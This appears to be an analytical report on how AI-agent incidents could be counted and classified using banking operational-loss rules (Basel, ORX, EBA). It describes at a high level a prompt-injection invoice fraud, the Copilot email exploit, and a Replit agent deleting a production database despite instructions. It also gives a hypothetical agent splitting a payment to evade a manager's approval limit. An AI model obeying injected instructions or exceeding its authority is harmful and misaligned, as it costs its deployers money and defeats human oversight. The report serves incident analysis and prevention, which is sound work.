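# Attributing and Pooling Incidents Caused by AI Agents

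## AI agents, incidents and the loss records that banks keep

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Companies use agents to write software, prepare research reports and buy goods online. Agents can also do damage, and people who want to prevent a repeat need a record of what happened, an account of which parts contributed, and a way to compare the event with others elsewhere. These practices are new for AI. Banks have kept records of their own mishaps, from mistyped payments to fraud, for more than twenty years, under rules that fix much of what a record must contain. Banking is therefore an obvious place to look for methods, though an AI agent differs from a payments department in ways that may matter.

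### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own only turns input into output. To read a mailbox or move money, the model depends on other components, which different parties control. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates the model from the system prompt, the scaffolding, the tools and the user's request. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts the relevant human operators and workflows as part of an AI system, alongside its tools and data.

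| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that reads the input and produces the output | The developer, through training data and training methods |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every use | The developer of the product; a deployer who builds on the bare model writes its own |
| User prompt | The request for the task at hand | The operator or another user |
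| Scaffolding | Ordinary software around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tool calls and applies checks | Whoever built the agent: the model's developer, a software supplier or the deployer |
| Tools | Browsers, code runners, mailboxes, bank accounts | Outside suppliers often build them; the deployer decides which ones the agent may use, and with what permissions |
| Human supervision | People who approve steps, watch the agent or can stop it | The deployer sets the rules; the operator applies them |

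A developer builds the model or the agent, a deployer puts it to use, and an operator instructs or supervises it while it runs. One company can fill all three roles. A firm that rents a finished agent is its deployer and operator but not its developer, and sees little of how the model was trained. Atherton and McGregor count the operator as a deployer, which they define as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used the system".

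Any one of these parts can fail while the rest work. A software agent may leave a bug in place because its scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages in the terminal, and improving the model would not fix that. In a 2024 case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the machine became unusable. An agent with less access could not have done that, even if its judgement was poor.

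Prompt injection involves several parts of an agent at once. Scaffolding typically combines the system prompt, the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched into one input, and the model has to tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Developers can train models to give the system prompt priority over text from users and tools, and scaffolding can scan incoming material for hostile instructions, but a scanner can miss some attacks. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out sensitive information without its user's knowledge.

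### Incidents, hazards and the public collections

Researchers and legislators do not agree on what an AI incident is, but much of the later work starts from one definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published it in May 2024 and gives it in full in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

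- injury to a person or group, or other harm to their health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the law that protects fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The Copilot exploit was a hazard. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found no documented harm to a customer and recorded it as a demonstration in *The Agent Incident Registry*. A month after the exploit, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly caused an incident without any attacker when it deleted a live production database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

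The OECD's list does not mention financial loss, though a payment to a thief presumably counts as harm to property. Atherton and McGregor name financial loss explicitly. They also count some near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, provided that something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, their database can record an incident if a bank employee stops a transfer that a voice-cloning fraudster has talked a victim into making. Under the OECD's wording, the stopped transfer would be a hazard. Their database usually cannot record an incident if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that laws in the European Union and California define particular serious categories of incident but leave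 the general term "incident" undefined.

Five public collections gather such events.

- The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from public sources, and its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026.
- The OECD runs a monitor that takes clusters of news articles from a service processing more than 150,000 a day and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
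- AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation, began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry.
- The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *How is AI harming us?*, presents a tracker that collects no events of its own but reclassifies 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, again with a language model.
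- The Agent Incident Registry, the work of Kumar and colleagues, is the only one of the five devoted to agents, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 through 2026.

These totals can't be added together because they may overlap. The MIT tracker reuses another collection's records, and the agent registry drew on incident databases among its seventeen kinds of source. The totals also don't measure how often AI fails. Only 184 of the 487 agent records involve actual harm. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers found and disclosed, so the share of records involving harm depends heavily on how active those researchers were. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to estimate failure rates from their data.

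### Operational risk, and why banks began to record it

A bank would record an agent's costly mistake under operational risk. The Basel Committee is where bank supervisors from many countries agree on minimum standards. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) defines operational risk as "the risk of loss" resulting from "inadequate or failed internal processes ...". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

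That definition applies whatever technology is involved. A bank that loses money through an AI agent has suffered an operational loss, whether the fault lies with a criminal, a clerk or a piece of software. The definition is much narrower than the OECD's, however, because the bank records only its own losses. If an outside contractor pays for the consequences of an event, the Basel Committee does not treat that payment as an operational loss to the bank. The harm from an AI incident may fall mainly on people whose losses do not appear in anyone's accounts.

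Banks had a strong reason to start collecting these losses, because their capital requirements came to depend on them. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors suffer. Basel II, the accord that the Basel Committee issued in 2004, included a charge for operational risk, and its chapter *V. Operational Risk* offered three methods of calculating it. Two applied fixed percentages to gross income. Under the third and most sophisticated, the Advanced Measurement Approaches, a bank calculated the charge with its own statistical model, subject to its supervisor's approval. The Committee encouraged banks to move towards this method, and the prospect of holding less capital may also have encouraged them. The Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010) reported from a 2008 survey that the typical bank with its own model held operational-risk capital equal to 10.8% of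 gross income, while the simplest method required 15%.

Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank's model had to meet a standard comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, which means enough capital for all but the worst year in a thousand. A bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method. Five years of one bank's data may include very little evidence about losses that occur once in a thousand years. Banks therefore had to use outside data as well, especially where they faced rare but severe losses. They also had to add scenarios from experts and assessments of their own controls.

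The loss records came from three sources:

- **A bank's own records.** These carry the most detail and have the closest link to the way that bank works. In most banks they also contain few very large losses, which are the ones that matter most for a 99.9th percentile.
- **Public reports.** News stories, court papers and regulators' announcements supply large losses from other institutions, and commercial vendors compile them. A loss that nobody outside the bank noticed never gets in, and an outsider often cannot tell how good the bank's controls were.
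- **Consortium records.** A consortium is a group of organisations that pool their confidential records under shared rules, as more than a hundred firms now do through ORX. Members can see losses that never reached a newspaper.

For outside records of either kind, the Basel Committee asked for the loss amount, the scale of the business where the event occurred, and the causes and circumstances, so that another bank could judge whether the same thing might happen to it.

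Supervisors needed the records too, because they were writing the rules. The Basel Committee first surveyed operational-risk data in May 2001. Its *Operational Risk Data Collection Exercise* (2002) then asked banks for losses event by event, to help the Committee settle the form of the own-model method. According to the Committee's *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003), banks also supplied exposure indicators for their lines of business. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, and it is needed to turn a count of losses into a rate. The AI collections have no such figure, because no one involved in them knows how many tasks agents carried out.

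The Committee has since withdrawn the method that let banks use their own models. Under the standard in force since January 2023, banks above a certain size put ten years of their own losses into a common formula, which uses no outside loss data. Banks must still keep good records. For each loss, they must collect the gross amount, any recoveries, and the dates when the event began, when the bank discovered it and when the bank recorded the loss in its accounts. They must also describe the causes, in more detail for larger losses. National supervisors may choose not to let past losses affect capital requirements, but the larger banks must still disclose their annual losses.

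The five AI collections resemble only one of the three sources that banks used, the public reports. They can usefully document events that a company would rather not disclose. But they depend on what someone chose or was forced to reveal, and Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases usually lack sensitive material like an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. That material may be the best evidence of how a prompt injection succeeded.

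### The invoice case

The following example is invented.

An AI agent in a firm's accounts department reads an emailed invoice that contains hidden instructions. It follows them and makes three payments to a false payee, of €30,000, €18,000 and €12,000. The firm later recovers €25,000 of the €60,000, leaving a net loss of €35,000. The agent had a payment tool without a limit, and an operator had left a login active. Each gave a route to the money, so closing one would have left the other open. Forty other firms that use the same model received the same email.

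This is an incident under the OECD's definition if money counts as property. A bank in the firm's place would record an operational loss with a gross amount of €60,000 and recoveries of €25,000. Neither label explains what went wrong. A criminal wrote the email, and the model, which the developer had trained, treated this stranger's text as an order. The scaffolding let the payments through, the deployer had put no limit on the payment tool, and the operator had not logged out.

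Knowledge of the case is split among several parties, as is control over it. The firm knows the amounts and the permissions it granted. The developer knows how it trained the model and may be able to find out whether other customers' agents encountered the same text. Each of the forty other firms knows, at best, what its own agent did with the email. The editors of a public database will learn only what one of these parties makes public, which may be nothing. What should people record about an event like this, who should record it, and what can anyone learn from pooling many such records?

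## Deciding what counts as one incident

Anyone classifying incidents or estimating how often they happen first has to decide what counts as one incident. The invoice case could be recorded as three fraudulent payments, one fraud at one firm, or one attack on forty-one firms. The choice affects later figures such as the average gross loss, which is €20,000 if the case counts as three incidents and €60,000 if it counts as one.

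*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, illustrates the problem with counting incidents without a single unit. Its index of AI incidents adds together harms that occurred, misuse that companies stopped, and harms alleged in lawsuits. The paper calls the index "very noisy" and concludes from it only that AI use is growing substantially faster than incidents.

### How a bank would count the three payments

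The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *OPE25 Standardised approach* requires banks to group all losses with "a common underlying trigger or root cause" into one loss event. For example, if thieves use customer details from a security breach to defraud many customers, the bank must reimburse each customer but records a single event, which may also include the cost of reissuing cards. Each bank sets its own detailed criteria, but it must document its grouping policy, make sure that staff across the firm understand it, and arrange an independent review of whether they follow it.

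*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) gave ORX members a more specific test. ORX's *Banking operational risk reporting standards* (2025) has since replaced that edition. Under the 2011 test, the bank looks for the "root event", the initial event without which none of the related losses would have occurred. If one wrong item of reference data leads to many mispriced trades, those trades count as one event. Several frauds that follow a common plan also count as one event.

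The three payments in the invoice case are one event by either test, because they all follow from one email. A bank that recorded them separately could leave out the €18,000 and €12,000 payments, which make up half the money, because each is below the €20,000 minimum in the Basel rules.

The bank also records when the event occurred, when it was discovered, and when the loss, or a reserve against it, entered the profit and loss account (the accounting date). In the invoice case, the start of the event could be when the agent read the email or when it made the first payment, and the firm may have discovered the fraud weeks later. An event can have several accounting dates, and the bank assigns each part of the loss to the year in which it entered the accounts. If a bank sets aside €1 million for a lawsuit in 2018 and settles for €1.2 million in 2019, it records €1 million in 2018 and the extra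 €200,000 in 2019, as one event. When losses are sorted by accounting date, a bad year may therefore reflect failures that happened long before.

A recovery counts against the gross loss only if it comes from a third party, such as an insurer or the recipient of a misdirected transfer, and only once the firm has the money. The firm's net loss is therefore €60,000 until the €25,000 arrives, even if someone has promised to pay it, and €35,000 afterwards. Both figures are worth keeping because the gross loss is a better measure of what the agent did, while the net loss also depends on how quickly somebody rang the payee's bank.

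The gross loss also includes some related costs. A lawyer's bill for pursuing the thief would add to the €60,000, but the price of a better email filter would not, because the Committee excludes spending on improvements after the event.

Some operational failures cause losses that look like the result of credit risk, the risk that a borrower will not repay, or market risk, the risk that prices will move the wrong way. If a bank's agent accepts a forged payslip and the borrower later defaults, the bank includes the loss in its operational data only if its capital calculation for credit risk does not already account for it. Market risk has no such exception, so if an agent buys shares that it should have sold and the price then falls, the loss is operational. The invoice case does not raise either issue, but losses caused by a lending or trading agent often could.

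### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

The editors of the AI Incident Database work from published sources and have no accounts to consult. They call each source document a report and attach it to an incident ID, which is their own short summary of one event. A later article or lawsuit about the same event adds a report but not a new incident. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The editors would add the regulator's notice to the existing incident ID.

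Some submissions describe a danger but no event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) reported in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that such material had piled up in the review queue. It included at least nine reports about Israeli forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, none of which identified anyone the system had mistaken for someone else. To hold such reports, they introduced the "issue", an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor and colleagues gave another example on the database's blog, a finding that small changes to street signs can fool an image classifier. The finding remains an issue until someone exploits the weakness.

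The checkpoints also raised the opposite problem, because the editors would be overwhelmed by nearly identical incidents if every misidentification became known. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the "variant", an incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident, has the same causes and produces similar harm. Each variant is numbered under the original incident, so variant 3 of incident 500 would be 500.3, after a prefix for the database.

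The current rules leave editors enough room that two careful editors could follow them and arrive at different totals. Atherton and McGregor prefer a looser "related incident" link when the system behind either event is unknown. They also allow a separate incident when recording an event as a variant would obscure a different actor, place or official response. A campaign can have its own record alongside records of notable events within it, but editors should not open a separate record for every transaction or target.

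### What one record means in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Without merging, their total would have been 24% higher. To find duplicates, they looked for matching identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same vendor and date, and similar titles, and a human curator reviewed every proposed match. They also published each merge decision so other researchers can check or reverse it.

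Automated merging is faster but riskier. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour described on social media, started with 895 high-scoring reports. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups if they named the same product and kind of action within 60 days and their texts were similar enough. The authors checked 14 viral incidents by hand. If two people lost files to the same coding agent a month apart, this method could easily count both losses as one incident. The authors accept that it may merge separate incidents or count the same incident more than once.

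The registry has a narrower scope than the AI Incident Database in that an event must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This rules out deepfakes and most attempts to coax forbidden text from a chatbot. But the registry also includes security tests and newly found vulnerabilities, many of which the AI Incident Database would class as issues rather than incidents. Kumar and colleagues handle the difference with a field for realised harm, which is true only if a real party suffered a real consequence. Otherwise, a researcher's successful attack on a live product counts as a demonstrated capability. One research demonstration counts as realised harm because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

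A campaign gets one record however many victims it has. If researchers publish a weakness and criminals later use it, the registry may hold two records only if the later event has its own source and raises a separate question of realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that records therefore vary in scale, and that giving each one equal weight does not mean each represents the same number of people affected.

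### One email, one model and forty-one firms

The Basel grouping rule works for a bank partly because each bank counts only its own losses, even when the common cause, such as a storm or a criminal gang, affects a whole country. A database that covers many firms has no such limit. Suppose the agents at all forty other firms also obeyed the email and each firm lost €60,000. The database could count this as one incident of €2.46 million or as forty-one incidents of €60,000.

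Banks have faced a similar problem. ORX's *Industry Loss Event Categories* (2023) apply when many firms suffer losses from a common cause, such as the mis-selling of payment protection insurance in Britain. ORX's members still submit their own losses, and the shared category shows that they are connected. The categories cover only large losses, however, so forty-one thefts of €60,000 might not qualify.

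| Whose rules | Three payments at one firm | Payments at all forty-one firms |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | One event | Forty-one events, one in each firm's own records |
| ORX | One event | Forty-one events, with a shared category if the losses are large |
| Atherton and McGregor | One incident | One incident with up to forty variants, or a campaign record and perhaps some separate incidents |
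| Kumar and colleagues | One record | One record |

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments as one of the field's unsolved problems. The right answer depends on what the count is for. If one weakness in a model harms forty-one firms, a developer who wants to know how many weaknesses to fix should count one incident. An insurer who has to pay each firm should count forty-one, as should anyone who wants to know what share of firms lost money.

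The broad unit keeps one weakness from looking like forty-one, saves editors' time, and can reveal the scale of harms that seem minor one at a time. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. One of its ten cases is the sexualised deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, whereas the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. EU law already makes financial firms combine recurring computer incidents that share a root cause, and the official reporting template on EUR-Lex has fields for such cases.

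The objection to counting these losses as one incident is mostly that it loses information. The forty-one firms gave their agents different permissions and had different staff watching them, and a single record with one total would not show which arrangements limited the damage. Someone would also have to identify the common cause before counting, and investigators often establish the cause last. A developer may also find it convenient to report one incident when forty-one customers have lost money.

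Grouping by cause also leaves open which cause to use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a practical test, which counts two failures as the same type if the same specific fix would detect or prevent both. The result depends on which fix the investigator has in mind. A filter that caught the hidden instructions would have protected all forty-one firms, which puts their incidents in one group. Ending the operator's login would have helped only the firm in the invoice case, and even there the payment tool would have remained open.

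The Basel phrase "trigger or root cause" has the same ambiguity. The trigger here is the email, but the root cause could be the model's tendency to follow instructions in text from strangers. An event defined by that root cause would include every prompt injection against the model until the developer fixed the tendency.

A record with two levels would avoid most of these difficulties:

- A parent event describes what the cases share: the email, the dates when it first and last reached an agent, and the evidence that links the cases.
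- Each linked occurrence describes what happened at one firm: the three Basel dates, the gross loss and recoveries, the agent's permissions, the people who supervised it and the outcome.

The parent record should represent the trigger, which has a beginning and usually an end. The model and its version can be labels, so researchers can still find every event that involved the same model. Amounts of money should be recorded only for each occurrence, because people might count them twice if the parent record also held a total. Anyone who publishes a count should say which level it refers to.

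This is close to what the AI Incident Database does with variants and campaigns. The main difference is that the database attaches a variant to whichever incident its editors recorded first, which may just be the one that reached a newspaper. Under the two-level scheme, all forty-one firms have the same standing. Errors are also easier to correct. If three of the firms turn out to have received a different email, an editor can remove three links without reconstructing what each firm lost. The scheme takes more work than a single record, and a public database would have nothing to enter for most of the firms. It suits a consortium, or a developer with many business customers, better than a small group of editors who read the news.

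### Whether near misses get a record

The forty firms more likely fared differently. At one, a clerk might have noticed the strange payee and cancelled the payment. At another, a limit on the payment tool might have blocked it, and at a third the agent might have ignored the hidden text. Atherton and McGregor's test depends on what prevented the harm. Under it, the clerk's firm had an incident, but the firm with the payment limit probably did not, because the limit is a built-in safeguard. The ignored email would not qualify either, since the editors do not treat every blocked attempt as a near harm. Kumar and colleagues can include a failed attack, marked as unrealised.

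None of these three firms lost anything, so none would have an entry in a Basel loss data set. A bank can still learn from such events without including them in its capital calculation. Gomez and colleagues note that Basel II treated data on near misses as an input to risk management.

The near misses in this case would be unusually informative because all the firms used the same model and received the same email. Comparing the firms that paid with those that did not could suggest which safeguards mattered. Public collections rarely allow this comparison because, as Kumar and colleagues observe, people seldom report controls that work. In a two-level record, a near miss is an occurrence with a loss of zero and a note of what stopped it.

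Recording every blocked email would overwhelm any database, though. Gomez and colleagues suggest a workable limit, which is to record a narrowly averted incident only if it revealed a failure that affects other systems or countries. In their tests, this criterion picked out an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where little harm had occurred but much more was possible. The forty firms' cases would easily meet the criterion once one firm had lost money to the same email.

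### Harms without a clear start or end

Some harms have no single trigger. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were falsely accused of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and just as hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Editors can create one umbrella event or one incident for each family, and neither option is obviously right.

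Atherton and McGregor date an ongoing episode from the first documented harm. The European Commission's reporting template also includes an end date but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not specify whether that means the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The Basel rules avoid this ambiguity by not requiring an end date. Banks add later losses to the same event in the years when those losses enter the accounts.

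Harm that is visible only in statistics is even harder to count as incidents. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that the AI Incident Database indexed harms to society as a whole, such as YouTube's alleged promotion of election-fraud videos to the viewers most inclined to believe them. Under the stricter October 2026 rules, a source that presents only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity counts as an issue rather than an incident until someone can identify the underlying events. This makes the incident count cleaner but leaves out harms that may be large.

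Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions" and argue that a system built around separate events cannot handle them. Their main example comes from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by that figure would never stop, but without one the harm would go unnoticed. They propose borrowing from how financial firms monitor fraud, by setting a tolerance for the normal level and responding when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. This seems right for such harms, but it requires companies to measure the same thing. OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" overlap but don't match, so nobody can yet combine them.

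Slow financial losses are easier to handle because there is a ledger. When a bank systematically rounds in its own favour and later has to answer for it, Laycock counts one event, however many customers it overcharged. The same approach would work for an accounts agent that overpaid every supplier by a few cents. The firm could open one record, date it from the first wrong payment and add further losses as it found them.

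## How banks classify losses, and what they dispute

After a bank counts the three payments in the invoice case as one loss event, it must decide what type of event it was. The Basel Committee lists seven types, but many banks have found the list too coarse and written their own. In September 2026, new EU rules added a second level of categories and a set of overlapping flags. The consultation on those rules raised several problems that AI agents make worse, such as how to classify a loss when nobody knows whether someone intended it.

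### Cause, event and impact

A good loss record separates the cause (why something happened), the event (what happened) and the impact (what it cost). The causes in the invoice case include the model following instructions in a stranger's text, the payment tool having no limit and the operator leaving the login active. The event is a theft by deception, and the impact is a gross loss of €60,000.

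Mixing the three in a single list leads to double counting. Suppose a firm's categories include "weak access controls" (a cause), "fraud" (an event) and "lost cash" (an impact). The invoice case fits all three, and if staff enter it under each, the €60,000 becomes €180,000. If staff have to pick one, some will choose weak access controls and others fraud, so both totals will be too low. With separate fields for cause, event and impact, the firm counts the money once and can still look up how much of its fraud involved weak access controls.

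In principle, the Basel list contains only events, so climate change has no category of its own. The Basel Committee tells banks to record losses from natural disasters as damage to physical assets, while a lawsuit over misleading claims about green investments belongs under failures towards clients.

It is difficult to keep causes out of an event list. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed rules for banks, consulted on a new list in 2024. One respondent complained that the draft mixed types of risk with causes, control failures and business lines. The EBA accepted the point and rearranged the categories in its *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025).

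### The seven Basel event types

| Event type | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Deliberate theft, fraud or rule-breaking that involves at least one insider | An employee embezzles money |
| External fraud | Theft, fraud or law-breaking by a third party | A criminal forges a cheque |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety rules, injury claims, and discrimination | An injured worker claims compensation |
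| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures towards clients, and flaws in products | An adviser sells a customer an unsuitable investment |
| Damage to physical assets | Harm to property from natural disasters and other events | A flood wrecks a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | A power cut stops payments |
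| Execution, delivery and process management | Mistakes in handling transactions, and trouble with trading partners or suppliers | A clerk types the wrong amount |

Each type has subcategories, known as Level 2, and the Committee gives examples for each subcategory. A supervisor may ask a bank to sort its past losses into the seven types, and the bank must document the criteria it uses.

The loss types are defined by different criteria. Whether a loss counts as fraud depends on who acted and why, while damage to physical assets is defined largely by what the event destroyed. If a vandal burns down a branch, the loss is physical damage, but if an employee does it, the loss may be internal fraud, because the Committee lists "malicious destruction of assets" under that type.

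### The invoice case with and without a thief

The invoice case is external fraud because a third party meant to defraud the firm. The model's weakness, the unlimited payment tool and the open login are causes, so they don't affect the event type.

Now suppose there is no thief. A real supplier sends a real invoice, and the agent misreads the account number and pays €60,000 to a stranger. The firm, the model, the tool and the gross loss are the same, but a bank could now defend at least three event types:

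- **Execution, delivery and process management**, where the Committee's examples include data entry errors and "model / system misoperation".
- **Clients, products and business practices**, where "model errors" appear as an example of product flaws.
- **Business disruption and system failures**, which covers software.

Execution fits best here because the agent was an internal tool rather than a product, no client lost money, and nothing stopped working. But if a bank sold the same agent to business customers as a bill-paying service, the same mistake would look more like a product flaw. Adding up the losses in only one type would then miss some of the model's mistakes.

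The distinction between an "error" and a "misoperation" also brings causes back into the event list. The person filling in the record has to decide whether the model was bad or the firm used it badly, and may not know. Similarly, in the original invoice case, a firm that never finds the hidden instructions will probably record a theft as an execution failure.

### Can an agent commit internal fraud?

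Suppose a firm requires a manager to approve any payment above €20,000. Its AI agent splits a genuine €60,000 invoice into four payments of €15,000 so that it can finish the task without waiting for approval. Nobody has stolen anything, but the agent has exceeded its mandate.

A clerk who did this on purpose might well fall under internal fraud in the Basel list, which covers theft and acts "of a type intended to" get around company policy. The best argument for treating the agent the same way is that "of a type" could refer to the kind of act rather than to anyone's state of mind, and splitting payments is a familiar way to evade an approval limit. The agent might even have stated that aim in its written reasoning.

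However, internal fraud also needs an internal party. The rules that the European Commission adopted in May 2026 define this as a party with "a direct relationship to the institution", or one for which the institution is jointly liable. Software cannot share liability with a bank. Its supplier could perhaps be an internal party, but nobody at the supplier planned to split the payments. If an employee had told the agent to steal, the employee would clearly be the internal party.

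The EU definition is also narrower than the Basel one. It covers acts intended to "defraud and misappropriate property" and omits evasion of company policy, so splitting a genuine invoice would probably not qualify even if a clerk did it.

Losses from trading agents are harder to classify. The EU rules place rogue trading under internal fraud. If an agent builds up a position far beyond its limit, the loss may look exactly like a rogue trader's, but the bank would have to record it as something else, most likely an execution failure, because no insider was involved. As agents take over work from traders, recorded internal fraud could fall even if unauthorised trading does not.

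The EBA's consultation suggests that asking banks to judge an agent's intent would be a mistake. The EBA's draft had separated intentional from accidental breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules. Respondents said that risk managers rarely know whether a breach was intentional when they record it, and may never find out. They also warned that banks would have to examine events one by one, that classifications could change later, and that calling an employee's act intentional could expose a bank to legal risk. The EBA dropped the distinction and now takes intent into account only where a bank can identify it objectively.

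Banks can at least interview their employees, but for agents it seems better to record the event as an execution failure and add an "exceeded its authority" flag, which someone can check against the agent's permissions. The EU's list has no such flag, although its market-risk flag covers positions that exceed a trading limit.

### Why banks wrote their own lists

The EBA points out that the Basel Committee has not updated its list of event types since Basel II. Several of the risks that now worry banks have no type of their own. A cyberattack might be classified as external fraud if it steals money and as a system failure if it shuts down a website. Losses from misconduct, outside suppliers and faulty models are also spread across several types.

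Banks responded by writing their own categories, which made their records harder to compare. The EBA reviewed the subcategories that most of the industry used and found that some matched several Basel types and others matched none.

The ORX consortium tried to reduce these differences with a reference taxonomy, which it developed with the consultancy Oliver Wyman and first published in 2019. ORX's *The power of a common language* describes a two-level list of event types connected to a separate taxonomy of causes and impacts. A firm can therefore record an event as external fraud without having to decide in the same field whether a supplier, a model or an employee made it possible.

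ORX has since built the taxonomy into the loss data that its banks and insurers submit. After the first round, it reported that many important risks, including those from third parties, become visible only when members use the Level 2 categories and flags. The broad types don't show that a supplier was involved. A breakdown of a supplier's computers is classed as a system failure, and a supplier's leak of customer data is classed as a privacy breach. ORX describes these first data as partial, so they are better evidence that the broad types hide supplier losses than of how large those losses are.

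### The European Banking Authority's standard

EU law requires banks above a certain size to keep detailed loss data, although the EU has chosen not to let past losses affect their capital requirements. The law also required the European Banking Authority (EBA) to write a common taxonomy for those data. The EBA kept the seven Basel types, divided them into 26 Level 2 categories and added a list of flags, which it calls attributes.

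The EBA based its categories on the ones that most banks already used. It kept those that belonged to only one Basel type and split those that spanned several. It then merged most categories that accounted for too few events or too little money, but kept some small ones that it considered strategically important or expected to grow. It also found places for the banks' categories that had not matched any Basel type.

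A bank must give each event one type and one Level 2 category. If several fit, it chooses the "most relevant". There is no "other" category. The bank must also add every flag that applies. Four of the 15 flags identify the line of business, and each event needs at least one of these. The other 11 cover subjects such as legal risk, model risk, cyberattacks, third parties and business continuity, and an event may have several of them or none.

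Under one rule, banks leave out any money they recover within five working days, which changes the amounts as well as the labels. If the €25,000 in the invoice case had come back that quickly, the gross loss would be €35,000 instead of €60,000.

#### Suppliers and cyberattacks become flags

In the Basel list, "vendors and suppliers" is a subcategory of execution failures. A bank that used it recorded that a supplier was involved but not what had gone wrong. The EBA replaced the subcategory with a third-party flag and told banks to classify the underlying event separately. If the company that hosts a bank's AI model has an outage, the bank records a system failure and adds the third-party flag and a technology risk flag.

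The EBA also replaced its draft category for cyberattacks, which was under external fraud, with a flag. Respondents had objected that a bank can't always tell an attack from an ordinary system failure, and some had suggested the flag. The EBA agreed because losses from cyberattacks can occur under several event types.

#### Model losses split in two

The EBA classifies errors in a model's design, formulas or assumptions as "model methodology", a category under clients, products and business practices. It classifies mistakes in implementing a sound model, or using it in the wrong context, as "model implementation and use", under execution. Some respondents pointed out that banks manage a model through its whole life, from development and approval to continuing use. The EBA kept the split because different parts of a bank generally handle design and implementation.

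With an AI agent, one company often develops the model and another uses it. In the version of the invoice case without a thief, the firm could blame the developer's model for misreading an account number. The developer could reply that the firm used the model in the wrong context, because it was never meant to make unchecked payments. Both might be right, but the record allows only one answer. The rules add only that an error due to AI "could fall under the scope of model risk" if an AI system is a component of the model. This leaves open whether an agent's misreading of an invoice counts as a model error.

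The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires banks to flag every loss in "model methodology" for legal risk from misconduct, and prohibits that flag for any loss in "model implementation and use". A bank that doesn't want to label an honest mistake as misconduct therefore has a reason to blame the way it used the model.

The annex also restricts the model-risk flag. It is compulsory for both model categories, optional for data management and forbidden everywhere else. This gives the two versions of the invoice case very different records, if a bank suffers the loss:

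| Field | With a thief | Without a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | External fraud | Execution, delivery and process management |
| Level 2 category | Fraud not committed by the institution's clients | Model implementation and use, if the bank blames the way it used the model |
| Model-risk flag | Forbidden | Compulsory |
| Cyber flag | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Third-party flag | Probably applies if a supplier provides the agent | Probably applies if a supplier provides the agent |

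A search for model risk will miss the theft in which the agent obeyed a criminal, although it will find the incident in which the agent misread an invoice. The model's behaviour was essential to the theft, and its developer may be able to make such thefts rarer, so this omission is probably the standard's most serious flaw for AI agents. The Commission could fix it by making the model-risk flag optional for external fraud.

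#### Causes are left out

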